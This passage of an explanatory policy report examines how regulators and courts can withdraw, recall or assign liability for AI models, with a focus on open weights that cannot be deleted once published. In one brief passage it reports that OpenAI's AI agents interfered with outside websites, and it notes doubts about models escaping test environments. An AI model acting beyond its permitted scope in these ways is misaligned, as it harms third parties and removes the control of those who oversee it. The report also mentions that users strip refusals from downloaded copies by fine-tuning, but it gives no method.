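The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Over the next two and a half weeks, it trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the filter in place for all its users. Mythos 5 also came back, at first for a set of US organisations. Conner (2026), in *Lawfare*, describes the government's wider approach as licensing in practice.

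Anthropic did not have to delete anything to comply. As Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, users of such models can use their capabilities but never possess the weights. Anthropic could therefore end access for everyone and restore it later, although it couldn't take back answers the model had already given. If someone had stolen the weights beforehand, the order would not have affected that copy.

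Withdrawing a model so easily can also hurt its customers. Anthropic complied but objected that the order took a product away from its customers over a minor weakness. It found that every other model it tested could also produce the one demonstration of an attack in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which generally publishes its models' weights. Fable 5's customers lost access for nearly three weeks, while people who had downloaded a model with the same demonstrated ability could keep using it.

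## Legal powers to withdraw or recall a model

The US order against Fable 5 worked within hours because Anthropic had never released the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand the withdrawal or recall of any general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including models that people have already downloaded. The effect of such a demand depends on what the law means by a recall and on whether the developer has any reason to obey.

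### What the Commission can request

The power comes from Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and is directed at their "providers", usually the companies that developed them. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model;
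- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU (large-scale harm from the most capable models);
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The last of these has no condition of its own, except that the request must be "necessary and appropriate".

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without a finding that they broke the law. The developer of an open-weight model can't promise that strangers will delete their copies of it, but it could, for example, commit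 to testing its next model for six months before publishing the weights.

In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a model off the market while it investigates. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and the provider must appear to have infringed the Act. The Commission would have to act very early for this to be of much use against open weights, since copies of WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice were circulating within days of their release. The power also doesn't seem to cover a developer who followed all the rules and still published a dangerous model.

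A "request" sounds optional, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry it out. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion. (Christoph also mentions a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information, but Article 101 contains only one ceiling.)

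The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models that came onto the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Many of the most widely copied open-weight models were released before the 2025 date.

### What counts as a recall

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system already supplied to deployers, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions resemble those in EU product safety law, which lawmakers wrote for products such as toasters and toys.

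The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall fit model weights badly. They cover AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot, while Article 93 refers to recalling a model, and the Act doesn't define a model recall. The Commission would presumably apply the definition of a system recall by analogy. But returning a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy, and the provider can't disable weights on someone else's computer. The definition also mentions only deployers, and the Act excludes from that term anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Under a literal reading, a recall wouldn't have to reach a hobbyist with the file on a home computer, or a criminal who isn't acting professionally.

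However, both definitions require only a measure that *aims* at the result, so a developer could carry out a recall in the legal sense while most copies survive. A fine for the surviving copies is therefore unlikely. Article 17(2) GDPR similarly requires only reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request. The EDPB's rule that technical impossibility is no excuse concerns the GDPR, and the AI Act has no equivalent. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaches before the release, such as failing to assess the risks properly.

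### A model downloaded a million times

Suppose the Commission requests the recall of an open-weight model that people have downloaded a million times, and the developer wants to cooperate. It could still take these steps:

1. Delete the model from its own pages and stop offering it through its own servers.
2. Ask Hugging Face and other platforms to remove their copies, along with fine-tuned and compressed versions.
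3. Write to the cloud companies and business customers it knows, and ask them to stop using the model.
4. Publish a warning and a safer replacement.
5. End the licence, if its terms allow this. The popular Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so people who received the model under it could lawfully go on using it.

If the developer knows 50,000 of the downloaders and 90% of them delete the file, 45,000 of the million copies, or 4.5%, disappear. The real number of copies would be lower, since download counts are inflated. The first two steps would probably achieve more than the letters, because they make the model harder to find for people who don't have it yet.

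A request under Article 93 binds only the provider, so a bank that runs the model doesn't have to stop, although it might do so to avoid trouble. National authorities can order particular AI systems that present a risk to be withdrawn or recalled, such as a commercial security tool built on the model, but they would have to find each one. Someone who posts a copy of the model as a hobby is hard to reach under either power. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of making a model available, which is supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition covers free supply only if the activity is commercial.

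The power is also limited to the EU market. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) points out that Meta has declined to release some of its Llama models in the EU, yet people there can easily get them from the download service Ollama. A developer could satisfy a request to restrict a model by blocking European visitors to its website, but people in the EU could probably still get the model elsewhere.

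### When the open-source exemptions end

The Act doesn't apply to open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules (Article 2(12), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 53 and 54 separately exempt providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share them, so a model licensed only for research doesn't count as open-source.

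These exemptions for models end once a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the limit. The models in *Deep Ignorance* needed about 2.3 × 10²², less than a four-hundredth of it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit, based on criteria such as its capabilities or number of users. The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. (Protecting weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download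 them.)

Cerqueira Da Costa objects that the system relies on providers to report their own computing power truthfully, and that regulators lack the means to check. This may be too pessimistic for open weights. Anyone can count the weights in the published file, so the main thing a provider could misstate is the amount of training data. The Commission can also test the published model without requesting access.

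A person who changes a model can also become a provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The new provider's duties then cover only the change. Removing safeguards or restoring hazardous knowledge takes far less computing power. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 0.05% as much training as the original model. Someone who did the same to a leading open-weight model and published the result would normally not become its provider, so the Commission could send a request only to the original developer, who doesn't control that version.

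This threshold makes sense for its main purpose, which is to spare a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes from having to document the whole model. But it works poorly for finding the person responsible for a dangerous version.

### No recall so far

The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 93 yet. It started with information requests, which the AI Office first sent on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not already in informal contact with the office.

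In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had interfered with outside websites, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents. An open letter from several civil society groups, also supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to be ready to go as far as removing models from the market.

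These cases offer little guidance on open weights, because both companies run their models on servers they control or rent. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

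### Files without a representative

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU has the necessary rules but can't enforce them against a file of model weights. A foreign developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU, but CEPS argues that this helps little when copies of the weights spread beyond any representative's control. It gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose app Italy banned within 72 hours in early 2025, while the weights remained available on Hugging Face.

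Cerqueira Da Costa also argues that foreign companies usually follow EU law because they want to sell in the EU. A developer who gives its model away and has no office or assets there therefore loses nothing by ignoring a fine. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from European data protection authorities.

CEPS wants the EU to put duties on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because most copies pass through them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a platform that only hosts someone else's model isn't its provider, so Article 93 doesn't apply to it. The proposed duties would probably hinder mainly casual users, as earlier removals did. CEPS itself cites file-sharing networks as one reason a ban on open models would be hard to enforce.

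Nobody seems to have replied to CEPS directly, but some events since June support its argument and others weaken it. In its pessimistic scenario, an open-weight model would match Anthropic's Mythos within 18 months. Less than five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that it has three levels. DeepSeek may publish a model's weights if its assessed risk is below that of the strongest model in a reference group of open-weight models. Above that, the release has to meet extra conditions, and at the highest level DeepSeek must first document a safety margin. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are almost exactly the four risks in the EU's code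 of practice for general-purpose models. This is some evidence that European rules influence developers whom the EU would struggle to fine. However, the policy is voluntary and DeepSeek can change it. It also governs decisions before release, so it wouldn't help if a released model turned out to be more dangerous than DeepSeek had thought.

### California and New York

California legislators met the same problem earlier. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability before training the largest models. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the final text covered only training and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer who had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers.

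To deal with the other copies in advance, the bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

California's current law, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, contains no shutdown duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model before they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also covers open-weight releases, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify.

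New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

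Under both laws, a state could therefore learn within days that a published model had helped someone attack a hospital, but neither law lets the state order the developer to take the model down. The Commission has more power under Article 93, though this makes little difference to copies already on other people's computers.

### China's framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in September 2026, states in its list of risks that users can remove or bypass the safeguards of open-source models, and that nobody can update or repair all the copies. It also criticises closed models for having safety rules that are opaque and hard for outsiders to check.

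The framework is guidance and does not empower any authority to order a recall. In an interview republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. The interviewer noted that it also sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. Addressing downloaders makes sense because only they can delete their copies, but the authorities would first have to find them.

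China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop producing it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter. These duties apply to a company that runs DeepSeek's weights as a public chatbot, but not to someone who runs the same weights privately, because that person isn't offering a service.

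## Who is liable when deletion is impossible

A developer who can't get a file back may still have to pay for having published it, and in some cases could go to prison. Liability compensates the people who were harmed or punishes someone for the harm, and it gives the next developer a reason to be careful before a release, but it doesn't remove any copies. So far, authorities and courts have mostly applied it to databases, social networks and cryptocurrency, and hardly any decisions concern downloadable AI models.

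### Fines for systems that cannot delete

The closest precedent for a fine involves an ordinary archive of tenants' records, including bank statements and payslips. In 2019 the Berlin data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million because the archive had no function for deleting data the company no longer needed. The authority treated this as a design fault under Article 25 GDPR. Deutsche Wohnen challenged the fine, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority can fine a company without first finding that a particular manager was at fault, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The case then went back to the Berlin courts.

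Article 83 GDPR caps fines for such design faults at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is twice as high for violating someone's right to erasure. These fines require fault, but that requirement offers little protection to a controller who picks a technology well known to be permanent. For example, a shop that writes its customers' names to Bitcoin today can't claim that it didn't foresee being unable to delete them.

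A developer of open weights has a better defence, because it is disputed whether weights contain personal data. If the developer can show that it tested the model for memorised data and found none, negligence would also be hard to prove. Under Article 83, authorities must consider what a controller did to limit the damage, so asking platforms to remove the copies should reduce a fine even if some copies survive. No authority appears to have fined a developer for publishing weights that it couldn't recall. If the problem is a hazardous capability rather than personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply.

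### About €100 for lost control

Fines go to the state, but under Article 82 GDPR people can also claim damages from a controller whose breach of the regulation harmed them, including for non-financial harm. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the harm.

The leading German case is about data that nobody can get back. In April 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper, data on more than 500 million Facebook users appeared on the internet. Unknown people had collected it using Facebook's phone number search, which let them find the account a number belonged to. The Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million in November 2022 for breaches of Article 25 of the GDPR, and thousands of German users sued.

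On 18 November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that losing control of one's data is itself damage, so claimants don't have to show that anyone misused the data. The court considered about €100 appropriate for the loss of control alone. The claimant's requests for an injunction, legal costs and a declaration that Meta must compensate future damage also succeeded, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). When copies can't be recalled, the declaration may be worth more than the €100, because a fraudster could still use the claimant's phone number years later.

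The law firm Loschelder (2024) explains that the court pointed the lower court to Facebook's default setting, which let everyone find a user by phone number and probably violated the principle of data minimisation. The fault was again a design choice made before the data leaked, and the court didn't hold Meta responsible for the scrapers' actions as such.

In its written reasons, the court told judges to consider how many people received the data, how long the loss of control lasts, and whether the person can regain control, for example by having a web page removed or changing their phone number. Damages should therefore be higher when deletion is impossible, and higher still for information a person can't change, such as a medical history.

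The EU's Court of Justice has been a little more cautious. In January 2024 it held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. An electronics shop had handed a customer's documents to the wrong person, but staff got them back within half an hour and nobody had read them. In October 2024 it ruled on a case against Bulgaria's company register, which had refused to delete a woman's signature and identity number from a published document. The Court held that even a temporary loss of control can be damage, but that she had to show she had actually suffered some, however little. At least one further case on the question, C-273/25, went to the Court in 2025. OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court in Bavaria, refused to wait for that ruling because it considered the matter settled.

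Taylor Wessing (2025) calculates that if all six million German users affected by Meta's breach claimed €100 each, Meta would owe €600 million plus legal costs. The total for a language model would probably be much smaller. If testers can extract the home addresses of fifty people from a published model, those fifty could claim around €5,000 at €100 each. The millions of others in the training data would have to show that their data could be extracted too, and most of them probably couldn't.

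### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Criminal courts have dealt most directly with a developer who says he can't stop what he made. Alexey Pertsev was one of three founders of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer whose pools nobody has been able to change since 2020. In May 2024, a Dutch district court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the judges traced $1.2 billion to 36 thefts and considered this a minimum.

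Pertsev's defence was that he had built a privacy tool, that users were responsible for how they used it, and that he had no technical means of preventing abuse. The judges answered that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in". heise's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes them as calling the contracts' unchangeable design "the result of deliberate decisions by the designers". It made no difference that Tornado Cash had at some point come under the nominal control of a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through software.

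The EDPB applies the same reasoning to blockchains, though the penalty there is a fine rather than prison. But immutability only deprived Pertsev of an excuse, and the judges still had to find that he knew about the laundering. They relied on group chats in which he and others had discussed thefts and stolen currency going into the pools. He kept developing the mixer until his arrest in August 2022.

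Hertoghs advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), a commentary from a Dutch law firm, asks what Pertsev knew, when he knew it, and how that knowledge relates to his specific acts. This is a serious difficulty because someone who learns about a theft in 2022 can't form a criminal intention about code he finished in 2020. The judges could point to his later work, which made users harder to trace, but the pools would have accepted the stolen money without it.

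Pertsev has appealed and has been out of detention since early 2025. At a panel in 2026, his lawyer, Judith de Boer, argued that the court had made the tool the criminal, and asked whether someone who can't change the code should be responsible "in eternity" for what others do with it. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group on Pertsev's side, gives no date for the appeal hearing, but the panel's moderator hoped it would be in 2027.

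The judgment would be hard to apply to a typical developer of open weights. The judges found that Tornado Cash "suits criminal use" and carried out the concealment itself, whereas most people use language models lawfully and a hacker has to direct the model. A developer would be in a weaker position if it knew that criminals were using its model against hospitals and kept publishing stronger versions without safeguards. Its lack of control over the earlier versions would not be a defense.

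### Roman Storm and the American shields

On 6 August 2025, a jury in New York convicted a second founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Prosecutors could therefore retry him on both.

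The conviction is more about running a business than writing code. According to prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal*, Storm and the others paid for infrastructure, advertised the service and took more than $12 million in profits. Storm kept going after the FBI had publicly attributed one of the largest thefts to North Korea. His case looks quite different from that of a developer who puts a model online and has nothing more to do with it, and more like that of one who also sells access to the model and knows what some customers are doing with it.

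The verdict may be overturned. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to jail Storm immediately and saw many possible grounds for an appeal, the journalist Morris reported. One is that in April 2025, before the trial, the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior official announced that the department would not bring new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralised and only the users control the money. The developers of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, had run a server that coordinated the mixing. They pleaded guilty and, despite the policy change, were sentenced to five and four years in prison in November 2025.

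A policy can change again, so the industry wants a statute. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would prevent the authorities from treating developers who can't control users' funds as money transmitters. Its supporters made it part of the CLARITY Act, a large bill on crypto regulation, and the final Republican text of September 2026 revised it again (Ng, *US Republicans Release Final CLARITY Act Text*, 2026). Two days after that text came out, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, which needed 60 votes (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill was still pending in late October (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026).

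Lack of control didn't help Pertsev in the Dutch court, but the bill would make it a defence. This makes some sense for payments, because a money transmitter by definition handles other people's money. For AI models, the same defence would reward developers for releasing the weights, which is the step that makes a mistake irreversible.

### Offences for supplying or keeping a file

Legislators can also make it a crime to possess a certain file. Everyone with a copy, including people no recall can reach, must then delete it or break the law.

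In February 2025 the UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool "made or adapted" for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In November 2025 the government proposed an addition that would let it authorise AI developers and charities to test whether models can generate such images, since testers could otherwise commit an offence.

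Who commits the offence depends on the words "made or adapted". A person who fine-tunes an image generator on abuse images has adapted it, and anyone who keeps a copy of the result possesses an illegal tool. Runway and users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would presumably not be liable, because nobody made the original model to produce abuse images. No court seems to have decided how the wording applies to a general model that happens to be good at producing them.

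For hacking, the UK already has a broader offence. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to supply an "article" while believing that it is likely to be used in a computer offence. An article can be any program or electronic data, so a file of weights would qualify. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Since some hackers will use almost any capable model, a literal reading could make criminals of most open-weight developers. This is unlikely because prosecutors are instructed to consider whether an article has a substantial lawful use. Germany's equivalent law covers only programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence, and the German Constitutional Court decided in 2009 that it does not cover tools with both lawful and unlawful uses.

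A possession offence works best when nobody has a good reason to keep the file. A hospital's security team might need the same model an attacker uses, so a ban on possessing models that can hack would need exceptions for many people. The police would also usually discover an illegal copy only after seizing someone's computer for another reason.

### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

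People harmed by a hazardous model will mostly want compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. Lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted as a product under its 1985 predecessor. Models released before the cut-off, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, stay under the old law, although it is unclear whether a later download of the same file counts as a new product.

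The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data that they didn't use professionally. A contract or licence can't exclude this liability, so the usual "as is" clause in an open-weight licence has no effect on such a claim.

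Free and open-source software is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is therefore not liable for its defects, even if a company builds the model into a product it sells. In that case, the company is liable. A business that gives its weights away to attract customers for a paid service is probably acting commercially. A licence that forbids certain uses may not count as open-source.

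There is also some doubt about whether weights are software. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book or source code by itself. A weight file does nothing until another program runs it, so a developer could argue that it has published only information. A court would probably reject this argument, because the weights determine what the program does and the preamble lists AI system providers as manufacturers. But the directive doesn't mention weights, and no court has ruled on the question.

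How long a manufacturer stays responsible depends on its control over the product. Normally it isn't liable for a defect that probably arose only after it placed the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was still within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates. A company that hosts its own model clearly has this control, so it must deal with dangers discovered later.

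Under the definition, a developer of open weights arguably keeps control of a file on a stranger's computer, because it can supply an update by publishing a new version. But according to the preamble, the manufacturer isn't responsible if the owner fails to install an update. A developer that promptly publishes a corrected version could therefore meet its obligations under this rule without changing any of the dangerous copies. It would still be liable for defects present at release.

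### A patient's claim over a downloaded model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in March 2027 under an open-source licence and sells access to the same model on its own servers. In September, criminals fine-tune a downloaded copy to remove its refusals and use it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital has to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers permanent injury. The criminals are never found, so the patient sues the company.

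She meets the first requirements fairly easily. The release was part of a business, a court would probably treat the model as software, and the directive covers her kind of injury. The hospital can't claim for its own losses under the directive because it isn't an individual.

Her main difficulty is proving a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, but a kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. The company would argue that the model did what a good programming assistant should do, and that the criminals had removed its safeguards. The patient would reply that everybody knew how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, so the weakness existed at release. If the model posed systemic risk under the AI Act and the company had skipped the required assessment,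 a court might presume the defect, but only if it saw the assessment as a safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries.

The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is objective, so the defence doesn't protect a company that failed to run a test others were already using. By 2027, tests of hacking ability will have been common for years. The defence would be more convincing for an ability that appeared only when users combined the model with a new kind of software. EU countries may also restrict the defence.

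The criminals' involvement doesn't by itself defeat the claim. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw in a product. That example involves a product that failed to keep an attacker out, though, whereas these criminals used the model as a tool against somebody else. The patient would also have to show that the attack would have failed without this model. A court can presume the causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

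She would probably lose if the company had tested the model carefully, and might well win if it had ignored clear warnings. A patient who received the wrong dose from a medical app built on the model would have a much better case, because the product itself would have given the harmful answer. The patient could sue the app's maker and perhaps the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component.

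Outside the directive, she could sue for negligence under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. No court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for a crime that a stranger committed with a downloaded copy.

### Hosts, distributors and conditional shields

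In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes dividing liability by activity. Companies that deploy modified models would face product liability for them, platforms would be liable for running models without a hardware check of what is being run, and people who cause foreseeable, large-scale harm would face criminal and civil liability. This puts the burden on businesses that are still active when the harm occurs and can change what they do. Gomes concedes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. The hardware checks are also not in general use.

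Liability could also back up the duties that the think tank CEPS wants to place on hosting platforms. EU law currently protects a host from liability for illegal content until the host knows about it. A model that can hack usually isn't illegal, so even a detailed complaint may not oblige the host to act. The Product Liability Directive applies to online platforms only in limited cases, mainly when the way a platform presents a product makes consumers think the platform is the supplier. A new rule could make commercial hosts liable if they keep distributing a model after an authority has declared it dangerous.

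Other proposals would protect developers who meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act in 2025. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publicly document how the model works and where it fails. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, proposed a legal defence for developers if an approved private body had certified their models.

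For open weights, these ideas could be combined into tiers. A developer would be protected from liability if its model stayed below an agreed danger level. A more capable model would have to pass independent tests first, and a developer that published without testing would have no protection. Protection would depend on what the developer did while it could still decide not to publish. The tests are the weak point, because a certificate would protect the developer even if the examiners had missed the capability that later caused the harm.

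### Causation, insolvency and the effect on research

Causation is a problem for every form of civil liability. Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't trace a particular misuse of released weights back to a source, so an injured person may not even learn which model the attacker used. If they do, they still have to show that it made a difference. With p₁ as the chance that such an attack succeeds with the model and p₀ as the chance without it, the share of successful attacks that the model is responsible for is

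(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose that 4% of attacks succeed without the model and 10% with it. Then 60% of the successful attacks would have failed without the model, which would satisfy an English court that asks whether the model more likely than not made the difference. But if the attackers could have downloaded a rival model with a success rate of 9%, that share drops to 10%. Moonshot could make this argument about Kimi K3.1 Pro, since DeepSeek's rival model did slightly better on Moonshot's own hacking test. It becomes harder to hold any one developer liable as the number of dangerous models online grows.

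American courts have been reluctant to make suppliers pay for their customers' crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by relatives of a terrorism victim because the platforms had treated the terrorists like any other users. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's lawsuit accusing American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. Both cases concerned aiding and abetting, which requires more than carelessness, so they don't rule out a negligence claim against a developer. But they suggest that such a claim would need evidence of something worse than making a product available to everyone.

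A developer may also be unable to pay. Suppose a start-up has €50 million and is about to publish a model with a 1% chance of causing €1 billion in damage. The expected damage is €10 million, so spending another €2 million on tests that removed the risk would be well worth it. But the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only €500,000, and on purely financial grounds it would skip the tests. Compulsory insurance would correct this if insurers were willing to cover such risks. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding high punitive damages in smaller cases where a much greater disaster could easily have happened. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had money, but only if a smaller accident came before the disaster.

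The third objection is that liability would discourage research and useful releases. At the panel on Pertsev's appeal, André Omietanski, a lawyer for the blockchain company Aztec Labs, warned that developers would leave the Netherlands and the EU. He offered no figures, and his industry has an obvious interest in avoiding liability. The concern is more convincing for universities and small laboratories, which can't afford a long lawsuit even if they would win it. The directive's exemption for non-commercial software protects many of them, but it also protects a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a company's model and publishes the result for free.

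## Should a model that cannot be recalled be released?

A developer can prevent a harmful release only by deciding against it before publication, although liability can make the developer pay afterwards. Ledger regulation suggests a rule for that decision, which is that anything that may have to be deleted should not be put where deletion is impossible. The EDPB applies this rule to personal data when it tells organisations to prefer other tools to blockchains. For AI, the rule would mean that a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers unless it can rule out any capability it would later want to recall.

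### The case for waiting

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them. A company that waits loses some months of benefits, but it can't undo a release that came too early. While it waits, it can offer the model on its own servers, where it sees how people use the model and can block misuse that its testers missed.

In simplified form, waiting is worth the cost if

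p · H > B · t

Let p be the chance that the company discovers, while waiting, a hazard serious enough to stop the release, and H the harm the release would then have caused. B is the monthly benefit that only downloadable weights provide, and t is the number of months the company waits. If B is €10 million, t is six and H is €5 billion, waiting costs €60 million in lost benefit and is worthwhile if p is above 1.2%.

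The weakness of safety tests strengthens this argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The developer of an equally capable open-weight model would have the same doubt but, unlike Anthropic, couldn't restrict the model after releasing it.

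But if tests can never show that a model is safe, the doubt never goes away. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the release of any highly capable open-weight model, however long the developer waited.

### Where the comparison with ledgers weakens

A person whose name is on a ledger has a claim against a particular controller, who usually can't refuse erasure just because other people find the ledger useful. Nobody has a comparable claim over a hazardous capability, which threatens the same public that benefits from the model. The law usually weighs harm against benefit for such risks, as it does with medicines and cars. That is a reason not to treat the rule as absolute, but not a reason for leniency, because an attack on a hospital network can hurt far more people than a name on a ledger can.

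A shop that writes to a ledger knows which entry contains its customer's name and can leave it out, but a model developer may not know what it will later want to remove. The developer also can't easily separate hacking from programming, as Moonshot's limited success with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. Hacking skill helps defenders too. When the Chinese company Z.AI announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

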